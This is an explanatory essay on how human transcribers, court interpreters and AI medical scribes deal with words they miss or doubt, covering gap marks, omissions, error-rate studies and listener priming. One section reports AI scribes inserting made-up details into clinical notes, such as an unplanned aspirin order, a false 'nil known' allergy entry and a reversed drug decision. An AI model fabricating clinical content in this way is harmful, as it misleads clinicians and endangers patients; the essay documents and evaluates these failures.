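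Zhou and colleagues counted these leftover marks as errors, as a word error rate (WER) calculation would. In one example, the transcriptionist wrote "no foreign ??__?? was identified". Many people with medical experience would guess "body", but the physician had said "material".

Physicians took much longer to sign notes than transcriptionists took to return them. Half of the notes came back from transcription within about an hour, but the median wait from then until the physician signed was over 23 hours, and one note waited 146 days. This partly supports AHDI's worry about delay. It also makes silent guesses more dangerous, because other staff could read the notes before anyone had signed them, as happened with the insulin dose in Alabama.

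Zhou's team also tried to get software to flag its own likely errors. Their best model caught 93% of the sentences with errors, and 72% of the sentences it flagged had one. But almost half of the 598 test sentences had errors, far more than in an edited note. If only one sentence in ten had an error and the model performed equally well, about three-quarters of its flags would be false alarms. A different kind of model looked for words that didn't fit the rest of the note, such as "Lasix" for "lithium" in a note about a patient with bipolar disorder. It found only 23% of the errors.

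### AI scribes

An AI scribe drafts the note from the conversation between clinician and patient rather than from dictation, so it has to decide what belongs in the note as well as what people said. When it leaves something out, the remaining sentences usually read smoothly. This is much like the closed-up space that AHDI warns transcriptionists about, except that a whole topic may be missing.

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at the University of California, Davis, rated 356 notes that an AI scribe had drafted about their own patients in the summer of 2024. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, made-up information in 11.5%, and information from the visit that the scribe had misreported or wrongly included in 9.3%. They judged that 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm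 if nobody corrected it. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another wrongly listed the patient as having diabetes.

This 5.3% can't be compared with the 7.8% of signed notes in the Zhou study, because the researchers defined serious errors differently and the drafts had not yet been corrected. In a separate set of 960 notes, physicians left 14.9% unedited. Many of those may have needed no changes, since 68% of the rated drafts had no reported problems.

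Sometimes the draft reverses a decision. Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, described a case in slides published by the National Academies. The scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus" after Yazdany and a patient had decided to stop the drug because of serious side effects.

*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record medication histories. The scribe made errors in only 46 of 2,160 details, but 36 of these were incorrect entries and only 10 were omissions. It recorded a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg and entered "nil known" for a patient who was allergic to prawns. If the allergy field had been empty, someone might have asked the patient about allergies, but "nil known" implies that this has already been done.

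AI scribes seem to do worse when the sound is poor. In a Veterans Health Administration study summarised by NEJM Clinician, 11 AI scribes and a group of human clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five simulated visits. Reviewers who didn't know who had written each note scored the AI notes lower, by up to 23 points out of 50 according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). The Hospitalist reports that the scribes especially struggled with background noise and masks, conditions in which a transcriptionist would leave more blanks. But only one visit had background noise and only one had masks, so the evidence about either is thin.

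Ontario's Auditor General reported in 2026 on tests of the 20 AI scribes the province had approved. All 20 had at least one problem, more than half produced incorrect medical information, and 45% made something up (C.D. Howe Institute, 2026). Most of the 20 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed (CP24, 2026). These figures are shares of products, not notes, so a scribe that invented one detail counts the same as one that did so constantly. Consultant Will Falk objected that the tests were several years old and that newer systems are better (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). The C.D. Howe Institute dates the tools to summer 2025 or earlier, which makes them more recent than Falk suggested, but AI has improved a lot since then.

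Better hearing would not stop an AI scribe from repeating an interpreter's mistakes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tested two scribes on simulated visits in which interpreters made 20 errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other 12. Ten of the errors concerned what the patient had said, and one scribe repeated eight of those while the other repeated all ten. If an interpreter leaves out a patient's remark about poor hearing, the clinician never hears it and so has no reason to notice that it is missing from the note.

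## What does an interpreter do after missing or doubting something?

A transcriber can mark a gap with a bracket or a blank, but an interpreter produces speech. If the interpreter skips a missed word, listeners who don't know the original language hear a complete sentence. To mark the gap, the interpreter has to stop interpreting and say that something is missing.

When a witness testifies in Spanish, the court reporter takes down only what the interpreter says, according to California Courts' *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2025). Unless someone makes an audio recording, the Spanish answer is lost, and a reader who later doubts the English has nothing to check it against.

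### What court codes require

California Courts tell interpreters, "Never interpret something you have not completely heard and understood." An interpreter who misses something should ask for it to be repeated or read back from the court reporter's notes. A read-back presumably helps only with questions, because the notes contain the lawyer's English but not the witness's Spanish. Interpreters should check unfamiliar terms in a dictionary or with a colleague before going on, rather than guess. The rule is much like the one for transcribers, but an interpreter, like a California stenographer, often has to halt the hearing to follow it.

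An interpreter's request for clarification can be mistaken for testimony. Interpreters speak as if they were the witness, so "I was at home" means that the witness was at home. If an interpreter says "I didn't hear that", the court reporter may type it as the witness's words. California interpreters therefore call themselves "the interpreter" and never "I", as in "May the interpreter request a clarification?" The Iowa Judicial Branch's *Code of Professional Conduct for Court Interpreters and Translators* (2017) also requires interpreters to make clear when they are speaking for themselves. In California they must address such requests to the judge, a lawyer or the court reporter, not the witness. A side conversation in Spanish could look like coaching, and most people in the room couldn't tell whether it was.

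Interpreters should also leave ambiguous speech ambiguous. If a witness says "It was not abnormal", the interpreter shouldn't simplify this to "It was normal", because the lawyers can ask what the witness meant. If the other language has no equally vague wording, the interpreter has to ask for clarification before interpreting.

The two states differ on words with no equivalent. California interpreters leave the word in the original language and spell it for the court reporter. Iowa interpreters ask the judge's permission to explain the problem, then give the closest interpretation they can. California's method works rather like a gap mark, since anyone reading the transcript can see that the word is untranslated and look it up. But it may leave jurors with a word they don't understand, so Iowa's seems better for people in the courtroom.

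Interpreters must also correct their own errors. California Courts want them to do this as soon as they notice the error, and suggest opening with "The interpreter would like to correct the record." The sample continues, "When the witness said 'house,' they meant to say 'cottage,'" which sounds as if the witness misspoke. It would be clearer to say that the interpreter said "house" and should have said "cottage".

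Washington Courts ask interpreters to correct only "substantive" errors. This avoids interruptions over minor mistakes, but an interpreter may not know which errors are substantive. For example, saying "house" instead of "cottage" makes little difference unless the property has one of each.

Finally, interpreters have to report when they can no longer do the job properly. Iowa Judicial Branch rules require them to assess this at all times and to report any concern immediately, whether the cause is noise, fast speech, tiredness or an unfamiliar dialect. A short recess may fix the problem, for example if the interpreter needs to look up slang. If not, a California interpreter can tell the judge that "the interpreter is unable to provide a complete and accurate interpretation", give the reason and withdraw. Withdrawing halfway through a hearing is disruptive and expensive, according to the Iowa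 code, so interpreters should turn down cases that are likely to be beyond their ability.

Under Iowa's code for interpreters, minor or infrequent errors probably don't warrant discipline, while frequent failures to interpret accurately are a serious violation. An interpreter who admits an occasional mistake should therefore have little to fear. This is sensible, but it gives an interpreter who has already made several corrections a reason to keep quiet about the next error.

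### An example from an assault trial

Suppose a witness in an assault trial testifies in Spanish, and the interpreter translates each answer into English after the witness finishes. The prosecutor asks what the defendant did. The witness answers, "Golpeó al hombre con la botella," and the interpreter says, "He hit the man with the bottle."

The Spanish doesn't make clear whether the defendant used the bottle as a weapon or the man he hit was holding it. The English "He hit the man with the bottle" is ambiguous in the same way, so the interpreter doesn't need to ask which the witness meant. Saying "He used the bottle to hit the man" would give the prosecution evidence of a weapon that the witness may not have mentioned. Either lawyer can ask the witness to clarify if it matters.

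The prosecutor then asks when this happened, and someone drags a chair across the floor during the answer. The interpreter can't tell whether the witness said "a las dos" (at two) or "a las doce" (at twelve). The defendant has an alibi until one o'clock, so a guess would decide whether the testimony contradicts it. The interpreter says, "Your Honor, the interpreter did not hear the time and requests a repetition." The judge asks the witness to repeat the answer, and the witness clearly says "a las doce".

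Next, the prosecutor asks where the defendant went. The witness, who has just been talking about the defendant's sister, says, "Fue a su casa." "Su" can mean "his" or "her", and the interpreter has to choose one in English. This time the interpreter heard every word but still has to ask: "May the interpreter request a clarification? The answer could mean his house or her house." The judge lets the prosecutor ask whose house it was.

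Twenty minutes later, the interpreter realises that they mistranslated an earlier answer. The witness had said "cuñado" (brother-in-law), and the interpreter had said "cousin". At the next opportunity the interpreter says, "The interpreter would like to correct the record. The interpreter said 'cousin'. The correct word is 'brother-in-law'." The wrong word stays in the transcript, several pages before the correction. Someone who reads only the earlier page will be misled, as will someone who reads a signed medical report without its addendum.

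### The cost of interrupting

The interpreter in this example stopped the testimony three times in under half an hour, and there are good reasons to dislike that. A lawyer cross-examining an evasive witness wants quick answers, and each interruption gives the witness time to think. Jurors may also think the witness is confused, when the problem was a noisy chair. The California and Iowa codes both call for interpreters to be as unobtrusive as possible.

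Some evidence suggests that interpreting can affect how a witness comes across. *Interpreting and knowledge mediation in the healthcare setting* (Major and Napier) describes a study by Hale of seventeen English–Spanish courtroom interactions. The interpreters often got the content right but changed the style, such as by adding or dropping hesitations and hedges. Hale suggests that this can weaken a witness's credibility and alter the outcome of a case. The study concerned how interpreters worded the answers, so it supports the worry about interruptions only indirectly. If added hesitations can make a witness seem less sure, repeated interruptions might too.

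A wrong guess can damage a witness's credibility more than an interruption can. If the interpreter wrongly guesses "two" and another witness says "twelve", the jury will think that one of the witnesses is lying or mistaken. A judge can tell jurors not to hold an interruption against the witness, but has no way to correct for an error that no one has noticed.

Interpreters can also avoid many interruptions. In their guide, California Courts advise interpreters to learn the facts and terminology of the case beforehand, to ask for a few minutes with the client to get used to their accent, and to request a better position if they can't hear. They also recommend working in pairs, usually swapping every 30 minutes, so that a tired interpreter can hand over before making mistakes. The drawbacks of interrupting therefore justify preparation more than they justify guessing. When an interruption is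 unavoidable, the courts advise interpreters to be "assertive, yet professional" and to raise a hand if nobody responds.

### When the speaker can't stop

All this is easiest in consecutive interpreting, where the interpreter speaks after the speaker has finished. *Problem triggers and coping tactics in consecutive interpreting (CI)* (Bakti, 2025) draws on Daniel Gile, a leading researcher on conference interpreting, to compare it with simultaneous interpreting. A consecutive interpreter who misses something can leave a blank space in the notes and ask the speaker about it at the end of the segment. The blank marks what was missed, as it would in a medical report, but the audience never sees it.

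A simultaneous interpreter can't do this, so help comes mainly from the boothmate, a second interpreter who can write down a missed name or figure. Bakti notes that consecutive interpreters don't have this help.

Recorded evidence is harder still to interpret. Oregon Courts says that interpreters working with 911 calls, jail calls and voicemail commonly face poor sound and overlapping voices, and can't ask for clarification. Interpreters there are not to interpret recordings into English unless the court instructs them to. In California, an interpreter who has reviewed a recording and doesn't expect to interpret it accurately in real time can ask for a transcription instead.

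At a conference the interpreter has to do something within seconds. Gile (2026), in *Techniques, strategies and tactics*, covers a range of coping tactics, which Bakti (2025), in *Problem triggers and coping tactics in simultaneous interpreting (SI)*, also lists. Suppose a speaker says, "Exports of ferrosilicon rose by 4.7% last year," and the interpreter catches only that exports of some metal product rose. These invented renderings show how the tactics differ:

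| Tactic | What the audience hears | Would they know that something is missing? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use a more general term | "Exports of metal products rose last year." | No |
| Tell listeners about the problem | "Exports rose last year. The interpreter missed the figure." | Yes |
| Refer them to another source | "Exports rose by the figure on the slide." | Partly |
| Omit the sentence | Nothing, then the next sentence | No |
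| Produce "parallel" speech | "Exporters did well in a difficult market." | No |
| Switch off the microphone | Silence | Yes |

"Parallel" speech means inventing a passage that fits the rest of the talk. In the example, the interpreter adds a harmless-sounding remark about a difficult market that the speaker never made.

Gile sets out five "laws" that govern which tactic an interpreter chooses. Three concern the job itself and can justify a tactic: recovering as much information as possible, interfering as little as possible with the recovery of other information, and maximising the impact of the speech. For example, an interpreter who struggles too long with "ferrosilicon" may miss the next sentence, so it can be right to let the word go. The other two, least effort and self-protection, describe what is convenient for the interpreter, and it is hard to see how they could justify a tactic.

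Interpreters can use the same tactic for good or bad reasons. An interpreter may drop a sentence to avoid missing the next one, or to hide a failure to understand, and the audience hears the same thing either way. Telling listeners about a problem is honest, but it interrupts the speech and reveals the interpreter's difficulty, so interpreters who want to protect themselves have a reason to avoid it.

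By the first three laws, using a more general term seems the easiest tactic to defend, because the result is less specific than what the speaker said but still true. Telling listeners about a missing item seems right when the item is important, as figures often are. "Parallel" speech seems the hardest to defend, because the interpreter guesses at a whole passage without telling listeners. That might do little harm in a speaker's opening thanks, but more in a report on exports.

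Researchers disagree more about omission. According to Korpal's *Omission in simultaneous interpreting as a deliberate act* (2012), Gile treats it as something overload forces on the interpreter. Anthony Pym argues that some omissions are low-risk and can be a sensible use of the interpreter's time.

In *Testing the Effort Models' tightrope hypothesis in simultaneous interpreting*, Gile tested the overload explanation by having 10 professionals interpret the same speech. The interpreters made mistakes in different places, and many individual mistakes were each made by only a few of them. When they interpreted the speech again, they made some new mistakes in passages they had got right the first time. Gile concludes that many errors occur because interpreters work close to the limit of their mental capacity, like a tightrope walker who can slip at any step. If so, the text of a speech gives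 only limited clues to where the interpretation will go wrong. The result also suggests why a boothmate is useful, since a second person will often have caught what the first one missed.

Korpal studied the other kind of omission with 11 trainees and 6 professionals, who interpreted two speeches, each with 19 added passages that listeners didn't need. The trainees left out an average of about 8 of these at 130 words a minute and about 10 at roughly 180. The professionals left out 7 and 9, but with only six people that difference could easily be chance. In a questionnaire, both groups rated their reasons about halfway between overload and a deliberate choice to make the speech clearer, so Gile and Pym may both be partly right.

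One of Korpal's dispensable passages was "Ok, I forgot what I was talking about." A conference audience doesn't need to hear that, but if a witness said it, it would be evidence about how reliable the testimony is. California court interpreters have to include even fillers and false starts.

### Omissions the interpreter doesn't notice

An interpreter can only ask about or correct an omission after noticing it. Jemina Napier studied how often interpreters notice their omissions in the dissertation *Linguistic Coping Strategies of Sign Language Interpreters*. Ten interpreters who worked between English and Australian Sign Language (Auslan) interpreted a university lecture into Auslan. The researchers filmed the interpretations, looked for omissions, and then went over the task with each interpreter (*Sign language interpreting*, Napier and Barker, 2004).

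Napier counted an omission when information was missing from the interpretation in a way that could alter the meaning, according to Napier (2005), in *Teaching interpreting students to identify omission potential*. The interviews led to five types:

- **Conscious strategic:** the interpreter leaves something out to make the interpretation work better, for example because it repeats an earlier point.
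- **Conscious intentional:** the interpreter doesn't understand a term, or can't think of an equivalent, and decides to drop it.
- **Conscious unintentional:** the interpreter holds a point back while waiting for more context, and then loses it.
- **Conscious receptive:** the interpreter knows that the lecturer said something but can't make it out.
- **Unconscious:** the interpreter doesn't realise that anything is missing.

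Unconscious omissions were the most frequent type, followed by conscious strategic ones. The interpreters may well have noticed most of their omissions, though, since the other four types were all conscious. Napier found that they were highly aware of what they had left out and why.

That awareness may be somewhat overstated, because the interpreters were explaining gaps that a researcher had just pointed out. Saying "I left that out on purpose" is more comfortable than saying "I didn't hear it", and some may have found a reason afterwards. Even an interpreter who honestly explains an omission on video may not have been aware of it during the lecture.

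Different types of omission need different remedies. A court code can require interpreters to speak up about a conscious receptive omission, the closest equivalent of (INDISCERNIBLE), but they can't report an omission they don't notice. Familiarity with the topic and with university lectures affected how the interpreters omitted information, so preparation may help, as may a colleague listening to the same speech.

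Looking back on the research in *Linguistic Coping Strategies*, Napier stresses that omissions are not necessarily errors. Major and Napier later examined omissions in medical interpreting. Ten Auslan interpreters each took part in the same simulated consultation, in which a real GP talked to a deaf patient about a broken ankle and the risk of osteoporosis. The researchers compared what the GP said with what each interpreter signed during one part of the consultation, which averaged about six minutes.

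The researchers classified 412 renditions, each roughly the interpreter's version of a single utterance. In 81, the interpreter conveyed less than the GP had said. The researchers judged 20 of the 81 to be strategic, including some where the interpreter needed to stop and clarify something. Most of the others lost only minor content or a softening phrase, but in 12 the interpreter omitted or altered the core message.

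The twelve serious errors were only about 3% of the renditions, but that is roughly one for every five minutes of interpreting. The true number may be higher, because the researchers did not break down the 69 renditions that both added and lost information, or the 24 utterances that interpreters left out. The conditions were also fairly easy, as the GP had worked with interpreters before, spoke at a measured pace and often paused, but seven of the ten interpreters held only an entry-level accreditation.

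Even a minor reduction can remove doubt that the speaker expressed. The GP told the patient that if her vitamin D was low, "probably what we would do" was have her take a tablet. One interpreter signed this as "we have to give you tablets", which turned a likely plan into a definite one. Major and Napier note that this could make the GP seem bossy.

The patient said afterwards that all ten interpreters had performed adequately, which the researchers take as a sign that the errors had not harmed her access to the information overall. This is weak evidence because she took part in the same consultation ten times and knew the scenario in advance, so she could have filled in a missing point from memory. A real patient would see the explanation only once and would have little chance of noticing a missing part.

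## What makes these marks trustworthy, and where do they fail?

A reader who sees one word marked as doubtful will assume the unmarked words are reliable. The mark is therefore useful only if unmarked words are right much more often than guesses at the marked words would be.

Suppose 300 words of a 10,000-word transcript are hard to make out, and the transcriber gets all the rest right. If the transcriber guesses all 300 and gets 120 wrong, the transcript has a hidden error rate of 1.2%.

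A more careful transcriber writes (INDISCERNIBLE) for the 200 words that seem most doubtful. The transcriber would have guessed 110 of these wrong. Only 10 errors remain among the 9,800 unmarked words, an error rate of 0.1%, but the reader loses the 90 words that the transcriber would have guessed correctly.

The benefit depends on choosing the right words to mark. The middle column of this table shows what would happen on average if the transcriber marked 200 of the 300 hard words at random:

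| | Guess all 300 | Mark 200 at random | Mark the 200 most doubtful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden errors | 120 | 40 | 10 |
| Error rate of unmarked words | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Correct words withheld | 0 | 120 | 90 |
| Word error rate (WER) | 1.2% | 2.4% | 2.1% |

Random marks leave four times as many hidden errors as well-chosen marks, but they still help because hard words are wrong far more often than easy ones. Guessing every word still looks best when measured by word error rate (WER).

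A reader of the careful transcript can't see any of these figures. They see 200 gaps and have to trust that the other 9,800 words are right.

### Why readers trust the unmarked words

The most formal reason to trust these marks is that, in US federal courts, the reporter or transcriber signs a certificate at the end of each volume stating that the transcript is correct. Under 28 USC 753, courts then treat the transcript as "prima facie a correct statement" of the testimony, which means correct until someone shows otherwise.

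Reporters certify the whole transcript at once, so the certificate doesn't show how sure they were of any particular word. In the Judicial Conference's sample wording, a stenographer certifies "a correct transcript". Someone who types up another reporter's notes adds "to the best of my ability", which would be more honest in both cases. The signature is probably useful mainly because it identifies a person whom lawyers can question.

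A certified transcript can be wrong. In the drug trial reviewed by the Second Circuit in *United States v. Carter* (1965), the transcript quoted a detective describing a street corner "where Bob, Lee and I entered my automobile". A narcotics agent had not mentioned any Bob, and the defence lawyer used the conflict in the closing argument to attack the agent's credibility. The judge checked the court's own notes and told the reporter to recheck the stenographic notes. The stenographic notes were indistinct, but the reporter now read "whereupon" instead of "where Bob". The judge explained the mistake to the jury and allowed more time for closing arguments, and the appeals court upheld the convictions.

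The stenographic notes made it possible to correct this error, but only because the judge thought to check. They would not have helped if the reporter had misheard the detective. An audio recording could reveal that kind of error, but the public has no right to hear a federal reporter's backup audio, which is generally the reporter's private property. Anyone can inspect the notes for free. This seems backwards, since few people can read stenographic notes and almost anyone can listen to a recording.

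Reporters also have to pass tests. The National Court Reporters Association, which represents stenographers, has run a certification programme since 1937, according to its *Emerging Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Certifying bodies require 95% or 98% accuracy (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, *Testifying While Black*, 2019). A transcript that only just met the 95% standard would have 500 errors in 10,000 words, about four times as many as in the example where the transcriber guessed every hard word. Finished transcripts should be better than that, because reporters can proofread them. But a licence is evidence of general competence, and it doesn't show that nearly every unmarked word is right.

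Transcribers must try hard to make out the words before leaving a gap, and they face penalties for unnecessary gaps. These rules mainly reduce how often they leave out words they could have transcribed correctly. The rules do less to prevent errors in unmarked words, since a transcriber has no reason to replay a passage that already seems clear.

Sometimes the person who spoke can check the text. Physicians sign the reports they dictate, and a witness who gives a deposition, which is sworn testimony taken outside court, can ask to review the transcript. Rule 30(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure then gives the witness 30 days to list any changes, with reasons, on an errata sheet. Review by the speaker is one of the few checks that can catch a word the reporter confidently misheard. But witnesses may not remember their exact words, or may want to improve them. The rule allows changes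 of substance as well as form, so an errata sheet can contain second thoughts as well as corrections of the reporter's errors. Trial witnesses don't normally get to review their testimony this way.

Finally, the transcriber should have no stake in the content. Under the Judicial Conference's sample oath, reporters swear to record proceedings "faithfully, impartially, and truly". People who type up someone else's notes also certify that they don't work for any of the parties, aren't related to them, and have no financial interest in the outcome. Having no stake removes a motive for resolving doubtful words in one side's favour, but expectations can still change what a neutral listener hears.

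Together these safeguards give good reason to think transcribers are honest and careful, but someone has to check their unmarked words to find out how often those words are right.

### Two transcripts of the same testimony

In the early 1980s, the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, ran a large comparison of stenographers' transcripts and transcripts typed from audiotape. It put tape recorders in twelve courtrooms where stenographers were already taking the official record. Whenever someone ordered a transcript, a transcription company also typed one from the tape. Proofreaders then marked the differences between the two versions on 2,483 pages from 82 cases (Greenwood, Horney and colleagues, 1983, *A Comparative Evaluation of Stenographic and Audiotape Methods*).

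On 680 of these pages, the researchers checked every difference against the tape. They found 5,717 differences, more than eight per page, leaving out optional items such as "uhms". The audio-based version matched the tape in 56% of them, and the stenographer's version matched in 36%.

Many of these differences were trivial, such as "don't" for "do not". Panels of judges and lawyers therefore went through the full sample and picked out 744 that were likely to matter in a trial or appeal:

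| Which transcript matched the tape? | Differences likely to matter |
| --- | --- |
| Only the one typed from tape | 422 |
| Only the stenographer's | 198 |
| Neither | 38 |
| The tape could not settle it | 86 |

The stenographers' transcripts therefore had at least 460 errors that mattered, or about one every five pages. The transcripts typed from tape had at least 236, or about one every ten pages, although some of these may have been visible gaps.

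Of the 6,781 differences the panels considered, only 98 arose because someone typing from the tape had marked a gap as "(inaudible)" or "(indiscernible)". In most of the others, two professionals seem to have produced different text without either marking any doubt.

The combined error rates were also far above the 0.1% in the invented example. On the 680 pages, the stenographers made about five errors per page, and the typists working from tape made just over three. A federal page holds at most about 300 words, so even the typists had an error rate of roughly 1% or more.

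The stenographers did worse even though they could interrupt and all 29 had made backup recordings. This weakens the argument that a page without gaps is more reassuring when a stenographer produced it. A reporter who mishears "include" as "exclude" has no reason to stop the witness or replay the recording.

The spelling results fit this explanation. The two versions differed in the spelling of 337 words, many of them names or technical terms. The stenographer was right in 142 cases and the person typing from tape in 35, with most of the rest unresolved. Reporters usually know when they can't spell a name, and a reporter in the courtroom can ask. Being there seems to help most when the reporter realises there is a problem.

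In 39 of the differences that mattered, the tape was clear but the speech was ambiguous, for example because people had spoken at once or swallowed the start of a word. One transcript had "include" where the other had "exclude". The best transcript would have given both readings, as Jefferson did with "your father" and "it bothered".

The study has several weaknesses. It is over forty years old, and only three of the reporters used computers to produce their transcripts, so it is weak evidence of which method is better today. The results also varied by court, and the stenographers were clearly more accurate in one of the eleven courts with usable transcripts. Greenwood and colleagues could not systematically find words that both transcribers had got wrong in the same way, so the true error rates were higher than the measured ones. The people who checked the tape knew the two readings they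 were choosing between, which may have influenced what they heard.

### Speech that the licensing tests leave out

Licensing tests don't measure how well court reporters transcribe nonstandard dialects. Jones and colleagues tested reporters in Philadelphia on African American English, which has its own consistent grammar. For example, "He been don't eat meat" means that he stopped eating meat a long time ago.

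In a summary also called *Testifying While Black*, Jones and Kalbfeld write that 27 reporters took part, about a third of the city's official pool. Nine native speakers of the dialect recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech. The reporters heard each sentence twice, followed by ten seconds of silence, and said the sound was better than they were used to in court.

On average, the reporters got 82.9% of the words right, compared with the 95% their certification requires. They transcribed 59.5% of the sentences correctly. In 31% of the transcriptions, the errors changed who did something, what they did, or when or where it happened. More experienced reporters did not do significantly better, and neither did Black reporters.

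Some of the mistakes were easy to notice and others were not:

| What the speaker said | What a reporter wrote |
| --- | --- |
| He don't eat meat | He's bindling me |
| He a delivery man | he's Larry, man |
| he don't be in that neighborhood | We going to be in this neighborhood |

"He's bindling me" is nonsense, so anyone who reads it should suspect an error. The last transcription makes sense but reverses the meaning and changes who the sentence is about. If the speaker was giving someone an alibi, the record would omit it and show no sign that anything was missing.

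In The JCR's *NCRA and PCRA respond to article on accuracy of transcription* (2019), the national and Pennsylvania court reporters' associations objected that this was not a fair test of their work, because the reporters listened to taped phrases, whereas in live testimony they can pause the proceedings to clarify what someone said. This criticism is reasonable. The sentences also lacked the context of a real hearing, and the researchers had chosen them for their dialect features, so the error rate for a whole day's testimony would probably be lower.

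But interrupting would only have helped with some of the errors. Language Magazine reports that 11% of the transcriptions made no sense. If all of these were wrong, roughly another 30% were wrong but still made some sense. A reporter may have doubted some of those too, but the text itself would have given them no reason to. Kalbfeld told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that people misunderstand speakers of the dialect "and don't even know that that's happening".

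The study offers some support for this. When the researchers asked the reporters to paraphrase the sentences in standard English, the reporters got about a third right, or perhaps fewer, since the summary also gives a failure rate of 77%. The reporter who wrote "We going to be in this neighborhood" paraphrased it as "We are going to be in this neighborhood", apparently without noticing a problem.

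Even reporters who do have doubts may keep quiet. Jones and Kalbfeld say that courts officially encourage reporters to ask for clarification but strongly discourage this in practice. The two researchers want this to change, and they recommend training reporters in the dialect. Jones has an interest in that recommendation because he helped develop a training course for transcribers, but it follows from the results. A reporter who knows the dialect's grammar is more likely to hear a sentence correctly, and may also notice when they have misheard it.

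Relying on speakers to correct the transcript doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Rachel Jeantel, a witness in the trial of George Zimmerman for the killing of Trayvon Martin, had to defend herself in court against a claim that she had said something in an earlier deposition. Jones listened to the recording and concluded she had not said it, as did the linguists John Rickford and Sharese King. Jeantel knew the transcript was wrong, but the lawyers could point to the official text.

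### Hearing what a transcript suggests

People can also mishear a recording because someone has told them what is in it. In Australia, police who have listened to a secret recording many times can give the jury a transcript of it, even if the sound is very poor. The phonetician Helen Fraser has tested how such transcripts affect listeners.

Fraser (2018), in *'Assisting' listeners to hear words that aren't there*, used one minute of an unclear recording from a murder trial. First, 76 people transcribed it without any information about what it contained. Fraser then asked 37 of them to listen for "Adelaide bank account", a phrase she had made up to vaguely fit the sounds. The other 39 listened for "At the start we made a pact", a line from the police transcript that had played a crucial role in the conviction. Earlier research had found that the police misheard that part of the recording.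 Everyone could then choose to transcribe the recording again.

| | "Adelaide bank account" | "At the start we made a pact" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrote the phrase before anyone suggested it | 1% | 0% |
| Thought they heard it after the suggestion | 100% | about 30% |
| Wrote it in their second transcript | 80% | 23% |

Of the 37 people who listened for the bank account, 25 said that they definitely heard it. The suggestion also affected how people transcribed other parts of the recording. Before it, 3% of listeners wrote "bank" in the first fifteen seconds, where neither word of "bank account" was supposed to be. Afterwards, 37% of those who transcribed again did. Some said they could hear more now that they knew what the recording was about.

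"Adelaide bank account" was an easy phrase to suggest because a quarter of the listeners had already written "bank account" on their own. The police phrase is stronger evidence. Nobody had heard anything like it before the suggestion, but almost a quarter of those who transcribed again wrote it down.

A suggestion can even make people hear speech in what may be only breathing. In 1994 David Bain, a New Zealander, called emergency services to report that his family had been murdered. A jury convicted him of the murders. Years later, before his retrial, a police officer thought that four seconds of heavy breathing in the call contained the words "I shot the prick". Phonetics experts on both sides agreed that the officer was wrong, and the judges kept the alleged confession from the jury, which acquitted Bain.

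In *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, Fraser and Kinoshita (2021) played the passage to 50 students. At first nobody heard the police officer's phrase, "I shot the prick". About a third heard "I can't breathe", and 19 heard no words at all. When the researchers suggested the officer's phrase, about half accepted it. In the group that received this suggestion first, nearly all who accepted it were confident, but all but one changed their minds when the researchers suggested "I can't breathe" instead. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to what was on the recording.

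The drop in the number of people who heard no words is especially relevant to gap marks. That number fell from 19 to 7 after the first suggestion and to 6 after the second, although the sound was the same.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011) gradually revealed evidence about the same case to 190 people. According to Fraser and Kinoshita, many listeners kept hearing the police phrase after seeing evidence that it was wrong, and the phrase affected whether they thought the caller was guilty.

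These recordings were far worse than ordinary testimony or dictation, so suggestions probably have much less effect on most transcripts. But the effect should be largest on words that are hard to hear, which are also the ones a transcriber might mark.

Transcribers who are unsure of a word should therefore ask a colleague "What do you hear?" rather than "Does that sound like 'fifteen' to you?" Before consulting someone who knows the case, they should write down what they hear. A medical transcriptionist who edits a speech recognition draft is in a harder position, because the software has already suggested every word. It might be safer to listen to doses and other critical details before looking at the draft.

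Australian judges also try to protect juries by telling them to treat the transcript as an aid and rely on their own hearing. This is unlikely to work if the transcript changes what jurors hear. It seems better to keep such transcripts away from the jury. In a case reported in the New York Appellate Digest's *It Was Reversible Error to Admit an Inaudible Recording* (2021), an appeals court overturned a conviction because the trial judge had admitted an inaudible recording and given the jury a purported transcript of it.

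### Errors that nobody doubts

A rule against guessing helps only when workers feel unsure. It doesn't help a reporter who confidently mishears a word or an interpreter who doesn't notice leaving something out.

Confident errors also make the marks less informative. Suppose the careful transcriber in the earlier example also misheard 100 of the 9,700 words that seemed easy. The unmarked text then has 110 errors instead of 10, an error rate of 1.1% instead of 0.1%. Without marks it would have had 220 errors, so marking still removes half of them. But a reader who sees the hard words marked so carefully may trust the unmarked ones more than they should.

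This problem also affects some speakers more than others. If a reporter often mishears a witness's dialect without realising it, that witness's testimony may have no more marks than anyone else's, even though it has many more errors. The number of marks is then a bad measure of how accurately the court recorded what the witness said.

A transcriber who honestly believes a wrong word is right won't mark it as uncertain, so someone else has to check the words independently. The Federal Judicial Center found thousands of unmarked errors by having two people transcribe the same testimony and comparing the transcripts. Doing this for every hearing would be expensive, but courts could do it for a random sample, or for the passages on which a case depends. The second transcriber shouldn't see the first transcript, and ideally would know the speaker's dialect well, because two people who don't know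 it may make the same mistake.

### What an honest gap can cost

Even when a transcriber is right to leave gaps, too many of them in a trial transcript may leave an appeals court unable to tell whether the trial was fair. The court may then have to order a new trial.

Louisiana courts ignore small gaps in the record that don't matter to an appeal. But they order a new trial if the defendant's lawyer, through no fault of their own, can't review a substantial part of the record, according to a 1999 Louisiana Court of Appeal decision. The state's Supreme Court had recently reversed a murder conviction in a death penalty case for this reason. In *State v. Boatner* (2003), another Louisiana case, the court described a trial transcript as "riddled with inaudibles" and held that the gaps were material and the missing words could not be worked out from context.

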